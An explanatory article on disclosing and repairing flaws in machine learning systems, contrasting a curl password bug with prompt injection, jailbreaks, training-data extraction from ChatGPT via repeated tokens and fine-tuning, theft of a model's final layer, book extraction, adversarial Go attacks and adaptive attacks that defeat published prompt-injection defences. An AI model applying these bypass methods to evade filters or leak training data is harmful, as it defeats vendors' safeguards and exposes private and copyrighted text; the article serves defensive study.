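# Disclosing and Fixing Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Systems

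## How software flaws are disclosed and fixed, and why machine learning models differ

Vulnerability disclosure is the process of reporting a security weakness in a product to those who can fix it, and later informing the public. The established routine for ordinary software is a private report, a fix, a public notice and a numbered entry in a shared catalogue. Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and other products built on machine learning models have adopted this routine. It only partly suits these products, because a model's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training to fit data, rather than from code that a programmer wrote line by line.

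The vocabulary for these problems has widened. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared reporting system, uses "flaw" for any conditions or behaviours that let an AI system breach a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. In practice, security professionals usually use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for a weakness that an attacker can use. A chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose in answer to an honest question has a flaw, even though nobody attacked it.

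### A password bug in curl

curl is a free program for moving data to and from web addresses, and many other applications contain its code. It can look up logins in a file called .netrc, which may hold several people's passwords for the same site. On 14 May 2026 Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research told the project about a mistake in that lookup. If someone gave curl an address with a username but no password, and the file had no entry for that username, curl could pick up another user's password for the site and use it.

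Rogers reported this privately, as coordinated disclosure requires. Under this approach, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes whether or not a fix exists. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre, CERT/CC, divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A coordinator can help when several vendors have to act together.

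Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, described how the project handles vulnerability reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). At the time, seven maintainers received three or four reports a week through HackerOne, a platform for private reports, and dismissed most of them during this initial sorting, called triage. When a report looks plausible, the team questions the reporter and runs test code to reproduce the failure. The team and the reporter then work out what triggers the bug and what it can lead to, agree on a severity, and draft a first patch, partly to check that they have understood the problem.

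Severity ratings depend on judgement, so the same flaw can receive very different ones. The curl team rated the password bug Low, the bottom of its four levels. Much of the industry instead uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns judgements about an attack's difficulty and effects into a number from 0 to 10. The curl team refuses to use CVSS, calling it "a broken system". Red Hat, which sells a Linux operating system to businesses, scored the bug 4.8, while the public catalogue entry gives it 9.1, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926*. Red Hat's analysts judged the attack complex and dependent on some action by the user, whereas whoever produced the 9.1 judged it simple and possible without any user action.

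The catalogue is called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and its numbers let everyone refer to the same vulnerability. The curl project is one of the organisations authorised to issue them. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), a copy of the catalogue entry, the project reserved a number on 19 May, five days after the report. It warned Linux distributors on 17 June, then released the fixed version, 8.21.0, on 24 June with a public notice, or advisory. That advisory, curl's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), lists the affected versions and the change that introduced the bug, credits Rogers and the author of the patch, and tells users what to do.

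Many people get curl through their operating system, so they had to wait until their operating system also released the fix. Red Hat's *Bug 2496760 (CVE-2026-8926)* (2026) records that the fix reached Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 on 21 September, 89 days after the advisory.

Some vendors run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope, usually with larger payments for more serious problems. In 2025 an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid people who had reported confirmed vulnerabilities in curl. Under its current policy, curl itself offers no rewards. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel observe that AI developers' bounties often cover only security problems, and propose "flaw bounties" that would also cover safety.

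Researchers also face legal risk. A company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which are ordinary research methods. Safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow its stated rules. Without it, a researcher who reports a flaw may also give the company evidence that they broke its terms.

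### Where a trained model breaks the routine

The curl team could take several things about its bug for granted. The bug had a specific location in the code. OSV's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, identifies the source file, the functions the fix modified, and the exact changes that introduced and removed the bug. The team could reproduce the failure with a suitable .netrc file and address, and a single code change fixed it. Every curl release has a version number, so an administrator can distinguish 8.20.0, which has the bug, from 8.21.0, which does not.

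Much security work depends on CVE numbers. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explained in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that scanning tools identify which version of a product a machine is running and look up the CVE numbers attached to it. When US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with a CVE number. A weakness without a number can therefore be left out of the process entirely.

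A trained model's behaviour arises from a very large set of numbers, its weights, acting together. If a model follows instructions in a stranger's email, an engineer cannot trace this to a line of code, whereas the flaw in curl could be traced to one function. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* concludes from this that models should almost never get CVE numbers. Its test is whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and whether a CVE number would help users of that model find and repair the problem. NVIDIA's answer to both is nearly always no. The main exception is a model that someone has deliberately corrupted through its training data. NVIDIA is a vendor, and its position moves the duty of repair from whoever trained the model to whoever built a product on it.

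Spring and colleagues point to a precedent for giving machine learning flaws numbers. The catalogue already has an entry for a weakness in MD5, a mathematical procedure for fingerprinting files, and every program using MD5 inherited that weakness. So a vulnerability doesn't have to be in one product's code to get a number. They thought numbers for machine learning flaws might at least connect the academics who study such flaws with the teams who run the systems. The disagreement seems to be about whether anyone could act on a number. Users of MD5 could switch to a stronger procedure, but users of language models have no immune model to switch to. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when AI problems, including prompt injection, should get numbers. The working group behind it attributed most of the problems to applications rather than the models themselves.

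Failures are also harder to reproduce, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that a report about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears. For example, if an attack works on 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. A vendor who tries it ten times will more often than not see nothing wrong. Repairs are hard to check for the same reason. To be 95 per cent confident that an attack now succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, a tester needs to see it fail about 300 times in a row.

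A hosted model runs on its vendor's machines, and the vendor can change the model, its standing instructions or the filters around it without changing the product name, so the name may not identify the version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location. Most of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

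Hosting has one clear advantage over the curl arrangement because a repair can reach every user at once, without a three-month wait for an operating system to include it. But when last month's attack stops working, an outside researcher often cannot tell whether the vendor repaired the weakness, blocked one wording, or changed something unrelated.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In prompt injection, a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The problem stems from how language models work, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. An application joins its developer's instructions and outside material, such as a web page or an email,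 into one text and passes it to the model. Inside the model, there is no firm boundary between the instructions and the material it is supposed to work on.

Prompt injection looks similar to an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a website and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. David C argues that current language models do not allow this separation, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Researchers are trying to train models to respect the distinction or to mark outside text more clearly, but David C sees these methods as adding a boundary that the underlying technology lacks.

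In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line instructing the model to approve the application, and the model complies. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes a document that it later processes.

In jailbreaking, the user gets a model to produce something that its developer has trained or set it to refuse, without needing a third party. For example, a school might set up a homework assistant to give hints but never full answers, and a pupil might get the full answer by asking for it as a scene in a play. The pupil is breaking the operator's rule, whereas the recruiter in David C's example, who is also the user, is the victim. This difference affects the repair. Preventing the recruitment system from booking interviews by itself makes the hidden line much less useful to the candidate,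 but the homework assistant has no comparable power to remove because the harm is the forbidden answer itself.

### Five ways a vendor can respond

In security practice, a fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation reduces the harm but leaves the weakness in place. Spring and colleagues expected machine learning systems to need both. Most of a vendor's options against prompt injection are mitigations. If someone reported the hidden line in the CV, the maker of the recruitment system could block the reported input, add a filter, retrain the model, restrict what the system can do, or change the documentation.

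Blocking the input means rejecting any CV that contains the reported sentence. The vendor can do this within hours, but it stops only that exploit (one way of using the weakness), and a candidate who rewords the sentence still gets through. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases because they can be reworded in endless ways.

A filter is broader, and can catch wordings that nobody has reported. It is often a second model that looks for anything resembling an instruction in the CV, or checks the main model's answer before it goes out. But it will also stop some innocent CVs and miss some hostile ones, and an attacker who knows about it can search for what it misses. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), getting past a detection method that is imperfect by nature should not normally count as a vulnerability. A new wording that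 gets past the filter would therefore probably not receive a CVE number for that alone, even if it did the same damage as the old one.

Retraining changes the model itself, for instance by teaching it to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. This addresses the cause more directly than other fixes, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. The vendor can measure a drop in the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their aim) but cannot show that the flaw has been removed.

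Restricting the system limits what a fooled model can do, though the model remains as easy to fool as before. The vendor might let the model score CVs while a recruiter decides who gets an interview. The hidden line could still raise a score, but it could no longer make the model book the interview. David C prefers safeguards like this, which do not depend on the model's judgement. He passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. An assistant would then lose access to its owner's sensitive tools while reading a stranger's email, which is a real drawback because many people want an assistant so that it can act on their email.

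The last option is to leave the product alone and change the documentation, telling recruiters that candidates can manipulate the scores. Ordinary software projects do something similar. curl's advisory suggested not using .netrc for passwords as an alternative to upgrading, and the project rejects most reports about uses that its manual warns against. The CVE Program also allows the organisations that issue CVE numbers to decide that a well-documented and widely known default setting is not a vulnerability. Users need to know about any risk that the vendor cannot remove, and David C advises against using a language model in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. But a warning is also the easiest response, and a vendor can use one to reclassify a reported flaw as expected behaviour.

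## Training data extraction from ChatGPT and what the fix covered

In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities got ChatGPT to reproduce thousands of passages from its training data. OpenAI blocked the kind of input they had reported, which stopped that attack. But the memorised text stayed in the model, and researchers later extracted training text with other methods.

### What the researchers recovered

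Language models memorise some of their training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much of that text an outsider could extract. They counted a passage only if the model produced at least 50 consecutive tokens, roughly 38 words, that exactly matched existing text. To set this threshold, they looked for accidental overlaps between newer news articles and older training collections, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that figure.

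OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from four public collections. This comparison undercounts what the model has memorised. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while the automatic comparison had found only 70. Neither method can confirm a match with private or licensed documents that the researchers cannot search.

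Under standard extraction methods, only 0.02 per cent of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to memorised passages, compared with at least 0.85 per cent for a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. The researchers attributed the difference to alignment, a later stage of training that teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant and refuse some requests. They then found that inputs based on repeating a single token could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text resembling its original training data. This behaviour, which they called divergence, raised the rate of memorised output about 150-fold.

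The team recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in usage charges. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. Others included code, poems and the contact details of real people. About 17 per cent of the outputs the team checked for personal information contained some that the model had memorised. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) raised the count to 27,171 passages, for the same $200, in a revised version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*.

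### What OpenAI changed

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), the researchers' own post, gives the dates. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper. On 31 July the team matched some of the output to a public dataset and realised that the model was reproducing its training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited the customary 90 days and published on 28 November. Other people had posted about the same behaviour in early August without recognising the output as training data, so the secrecy was only partial.

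Neither the paper nor the post describes OpenAI's fix. The most detailed account is *Bye Bye Bye*, by Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its products. They write that OpenAI began to reject inputs that repeated a single token many times. They are inconsistent about whether this began before or after the paper came out, but they saw the filter working on 4 January 2024. Reporters had also received a refusal when they tried the attack for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*.

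The filter may have followed the report too closely. Nasr and colleagues had written that asking the model to repeat a word made up of several tokens never caused divergence. Breitenbach and Wood found that repeating a two-token sequence could cause it, and that the filter let such sequences through. They got GPT-3.5 to output more than 100 tokens of a software tool's documentation, and GPT-4 to output a close copy of a passage from Genesis. These texts were harmless, but they showed that training data could still be extracted this way.

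Dropbox reported this on 24 January 2024. OpenAI asked for 90 days, confirmed the findings as vulnerabilities, and by 29 January was blocking repeated sequences as well. It let Dropbox publish in March, before the 90 days were up. Dropbox had also warned that some short requests could take the model many minutes to process and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI added a time limit for such requests but did not confirm that the problem was a bug.

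### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

In their post, the researchers had predicted this sort of gap. They wrote that a filter for repeated words was "just a patch to the exploit, not a fix for the vulnerability". The exploit was one kind of input, but they saw two underlying weaknesses: the model had memorised a significant fraction of its training text, and it could diverge from its chatbot behaviour. An attacker might combine these weaknesses using inputs that looked nothing like the reported one.

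OpenAI could have fixed the problem by preventing divergence only if alignment is a barrier that a vendor can make reliable, and the 2025 version of the work gives a reason to doubt this. One could still argue that the real vulnerability was alignment's failure to keep memorised text inside the model, where it does no harm. That argument has some force, since all the large language models that the team studied memorise something.

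Nasr, Rando and colleagues used fine-tuning, an ordinary service OpenAI sold that let customers train its models further on their own examples. For about $3, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to continue a piece of text instead of holding a conversation. Nearly 17 per cent of the tokens it then produced belonged to memorised passages that were not among the fine-tuning examples, about six times the rate of the divergence attack. The researchers also gave the model the openings of passages they had extracted in the earlier attack but left out of the fine-tuning. It produced the next 50 tokens exactly in over 75 per cent of cases.

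A filter for repeated tokens doesn't stop the fine-tuning attack, because its inputs contain no repeated tokens. Both attacks reached the same stored text, which supports the researchers' decision to treat memorisation as the underlying problem. They reported that OpenAI had patched their specific divergence attack, but that the model was still vulnerable to divergence in general. They also reported that the fine-tuning attack looked hard to stop without significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

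### What a real fix would need

More alignment training would probably hide memorized text better without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave the model the beginning of each in an ordinary request. It completed only 3.5 per cent of them, while the sibling model without conversational training completed 75 per cent. Despite their different later training, both models still held the passages from pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from web text and books. A vendor checking a repair with the usual test could be misled, because that test would have found almost nothing in ChatGPT.

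Models are more likely to memorise text that they see many times, so removing duplicates from the training data might reduce memorisation. The researchers tested this on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had trained versions with and without duplicates removed. For the larger model they tested, the estimated number of memorised 50-token sequences was about 6.76 million either way. They attributed this to the coarse method of removal, so a finer one might do better.

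A vendor could also reduce memorisation by training for fewer passes over the same data. But long training lets a smaller model match a bigger one, and smaller models are cheaper to run. With fewer passes, a service with as many users as ChatGPT would need a bigger model for the same quality and would pay more for every answer. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had made many passes over its data but could not confirm it.

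The surest way to remove a particular document is to take it out of the data and train the model again. This would mean repeating pre-training, which often takes orders of magnitude longer than fine-tuning, and the new model would memorise other things unless the vendor also changed how it trained. The researchers estimated that text memorised verbatim took up about 10 per cent of the capacity of one open model, GPT-Neo 6B, but they left open whether the model would have been better or worse without it.

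A vendor could instead filter the output by comparing each answer with protected text before sending it, as Google does for its Gemini models. But the vendor has to keep a searchable copy of everything it wants to protect, and slightly altered text may still get through. Filtering was about all OpenAI could realistically do within a 90-day deadline for a model already in use, since removing the memorised text would have to wait for the next model.

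### Changing the interface in 2024

Some of the same researchers soon reported a leak of part of the model itself, and this time the vendors could address the cause more directly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity about the coordinates. They also worked out the internal width of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had kept secret.

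The attack relies on a fact of linear algebra. Before choosing a token, a model summarises the text so far as a list of *h* numbers. The final layer, a matrix **W**, turns this into *l* scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = **W** × summary

The width *h* is much smaller than *l*. In the LLaMA models, for example, *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192, while *l* is 32,000. At most *h* of the lists of scores an outsider collects can be linearly independent. Once the outsider has *h* independent lists, every further list is a linear combination of them. The outsider can therefore find *h* by counting the independent lists, and can also use the lists to determine **W**, up to that ambiguity.

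OpenAI and Google did not show customers the full scores. They offered one setting, called logit bias, that raised or lowered the chance of chosen tokens, and another that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Someone who used both settings together could reconstruct the scores.

In their post about the work, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers say that in December 2023 they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked there. OpenAI, which employed one of the researchers, had given permission for the test. It confirmed the results and asked the team not to publish the width of GPT-3.5, and the researchers deleted the data they had taken. Google changed its interface after the 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the use of the two settings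 together.

That fix came closer to the cause because every version of the attack needs precise information about the scores. Restricting that information therefore also hinders variants that nobody has reported, whereas OpenAI's first filter failed against a sequence only one token longer. The vendors also did not have to remove anything from the model, since the flaw was that outsiders could read its final layer, which the model needs. Memorised text, however, comes out as ordinary prose, which is what customers pay for, so there is no comparable setting to switch off.

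Carlini and colleagues estimated that using both settings together made the attack ten times cheaper, so separating them made it more expensive but still possible. Removing logit bias would have gone further, but customers had legitimate uses for it, such as keeping a model's output to a required format. Vendors that had never offered logit bias, including Anthropic, were not vulnerable. The stakes were lower than in 2023, since the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

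### Extracting books from four companies' models

Memorisation was still a problem two years after the ChatGPT disclosure. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They counted only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words, in the order of the original book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they obtained these results from one run on each model:

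| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the main extraction run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. Most of the other experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. GPT-4.1's figure was low because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and a procedure that restarted at each chapter recovered more. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. The extraction failed on all four.

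On 9 September 2025 the researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and said they would publish after 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice; the paper records no acknowledgement from xAI. On 29 November the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product. They did not attribute this to their report, and companies retire old models for many reasons. When the disclosure period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The paper does not name them, so it is unclear which companies, if any, had fixed anything.

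A follow-up, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026), returned to fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a plausible task for a writing assistant. The models then reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels made them reproduce text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked similarly well, but training on machine-written stories had little effect. A vendor therefore could not prevent this extraction just by rejecting copyrighted fine-tuning data.

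The headline percentages need to be read with care because Liu and colleagues counted any matching run of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. When they trained on one author and tested on others, about three-quarters of the matched text came from runs of five to nine words. Ahmed and colleagues would have discarded those runs unless they joined into longer blocks. But some results hold up under a stricter count. For example, GPT-4o reproduced nearly 69 per cent of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

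Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. On their measure, the original model reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book. Assistant training cut this to 10.5–24.5 per cent, and fine-tuning raised it again to 49.7–80.3 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that alignment suppresses memorised text without deleting it.

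Copyright law may affect which repair vendors choose. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". In a 2025 report, the Office gave weight to whether a developer has effective safeguards against reproducing protected text, which gives developers a reason to build good filters. A German court has held that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. A company that described memorisation as the vulnerability could be conceding part of a lawsuit, but it would concede much less by blocking a reported input.

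## Tests of repair on Go programs and language model defences

A small variation got past OpenAI's first filter for repeated tokens. A single case can't show how often variations get past a fix, so researchers have repaired systems against known attacks and then searched for new ones. The repairs usually stopped the known attacks, but new attacks often succeeded, although in several experiments they required more resources or worked less often than before the repair.

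### Two flaws in KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They could not inspect KataGo's network, but they could run a copy and see how it would respond to any position.

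Their first attacking program tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. With the rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. The repaired program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, so the rule weakened it only slightly. A rule could fix this flaw because the researchers could state exactly when passing is safe, whatever the attacker does.

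They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. This attacker found a different weakness, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker was generally bad at Go and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time, without computer help.

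KataGo's developers responded by retraining the program, starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from December 2022 in positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used 32 steps of search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 steps of search, still by capturing rings. The extra training took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 1,155 days, and gained fewer wins for the computing power than the original attack had.

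### Three defences for Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would do better. They began with KataGo's own retraining, which had by then gone on for more than twice as long. The original cyclic attacker never beat the retrained program. After further training with 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence, the attacker won up to 92 per cent of games. Another attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps of search. It exploited a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit.

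In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the practice games. The researchers trained another ring-capturing attacker, which won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps of search.

The second defence automated this contest. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker, trained against that final version, won 42 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 per cent at 512 steps, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 steps, so the nine rounds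 gave some protection when KataGo searched more.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. The researchers trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 steps. After further training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 steps. This rules out the convolutional design as the cause. The researchers suspect self-play instead, since a program trained only against its own style of play may never learn to check for such attacks.

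| Defence | Original cyclic attack: games won | Newly trained attacks: games won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | 0% | Up to 92%; 56% at 65,536 search steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Low single digits | 81% at 512 steps; 42% at 65,536 steps |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 steps |

Most of the reliable new attacks still captured a ring of stones, but the size of the ring or the stones inside it varied. A human who understands why a ring is in danger can easily handle all of these variations. KataGo was trained on many examples without learning what they had in common, which is the strongest reason to doubt that retraining on reported attacks removes the underlying flaw.

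Tseng and colleagues still thought a full repair might be possible. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, so the bottleneck was finding new attacks rather than defending against known ones. If researchers could find attacks faster, a defender might be able to train on enough of them to cover the whole class.

The researchers could play a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Attackers would often lack this advantage against a commercial product, because a company that hosts a model can limit requests and close accounts. But once somebody has found an attack, other people may not need that access, as the expert's wins by hand show. The original cyclic attacker also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained on. In other respects, a Go program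 should be easier to defend than a chatbot, since an attacker can only make legal moves and the rules determine who won.

### Re-testing twelve defences for language models

Researchers who propose a defence for language models often test it on a fixed list of old attacks, which is like testing the retrained KataGo only against the original attacker. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with a particular defence in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to re-test twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from the reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent.

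| Approach | Defences | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
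| A hidden test that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76–95% |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching themselves, so the comparison with the adaptive attacks is fairly direct for those two. The fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent.

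The three trained defences failed for much the same reason as KataGo's retraining. Their developers had generated attacks and taught the models to resist them, but the models did not learn to resist other kinds of attack. In earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when it kept searching for new attacks, and even then only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

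Few tests measure how much secrecy helps a defence. In tests of MELON, keeping the design secret stopped some attacks, but most still succeeded. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. The automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of this design, and 95 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it full details.

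The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked a range of models and defences. The participants beat every challenge, while an automated search that the researchers ran on a subset of the challenges succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A challenge counted as beaten if any participant managed it, so the human result is weak evidence of how well one person would do.

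Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. When they tested filters, they let the attacker see the filter's confidence score, which many products would hide. One of their methods ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each task and retrained the attacking model between sessions. A success rate of 90 per cent under these conditions does not predict how often a casual user of a product would succeed, and the researchers thought that filters were useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But the results show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is poor evidence of a repair.

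*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later re-tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign and reached a similar conclusion, with lower attack success rates. The defences again did well against fixed attacks, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. The adaptive test used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate over all cases would probably be lower. How badly a defence fails seems to depend a good deal on the attacker and the set-up.

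### Filters built from a few jailbreaks

The best early evidence that a patch can generalise comes from *Rapid Response* by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), who assumed that no defence would stop every jailbreak and asked how many a vendor could block after seeing a few. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then made about 1,000 attempts to write variations on each strategy, aimed at different forbidden requests. The researchers mixed these variations with ordinary queries to train a filter that checks each request before it reaches the main model.

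The filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions of each strategy that it had not seen, such as the same trick with a different encoding. Across the two sets combined, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time without the machine-written variations, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the researchers used all of them.

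The type of filter also mattered. In another version, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known examples. These patterns worked well on attacks using the same strategies but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. OpenAI's filter for repeated tokens sounds closer to a text pattern than to a trained filter, which may be why a small change got past it.

Peng and colleagues called the altered attacks "out-of-distribution", but each closely resembled an attack used to update the filter. The experiment did not measure protection against a wholly new strategy. The updated filter blocked more than one reported wording, but nobody searched for attacks that would get past it, as the Go researchers did with KataGo. It may therefore not withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

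Tests on less closely related attacks had similar results. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise the building blocks of jailbreaks. The model also resisted some types of jailbreak absent from its training, but did better when the new types were related to those it had trained on.

Testing a repair only on the reported example is risky in ordinary software too. In *P2Patch* (2026), an automated system wrote patches for software vulnerabilities, and a second agent tried to get around them. In 41 of 101 runs, the patch stopped the original exploit but the agent found another way to trigger the same vulnerability. The figure may not apply to patches that people write.

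For rapid response to work outside the laboratory, a vendor must notice a new jailbreak, preferably before many people have used it, and update the filter quickly. The approach suits harms that build up over many uses, because the first few successes do limited damage, but it is much less suitable where a single answer could do serious harm. The filter must also let ordinary users keep using the product. After training, it refused only slightly more harmless queries than before, although it had trained on queries from the same collection as the test queries, which probably kept refusals low.

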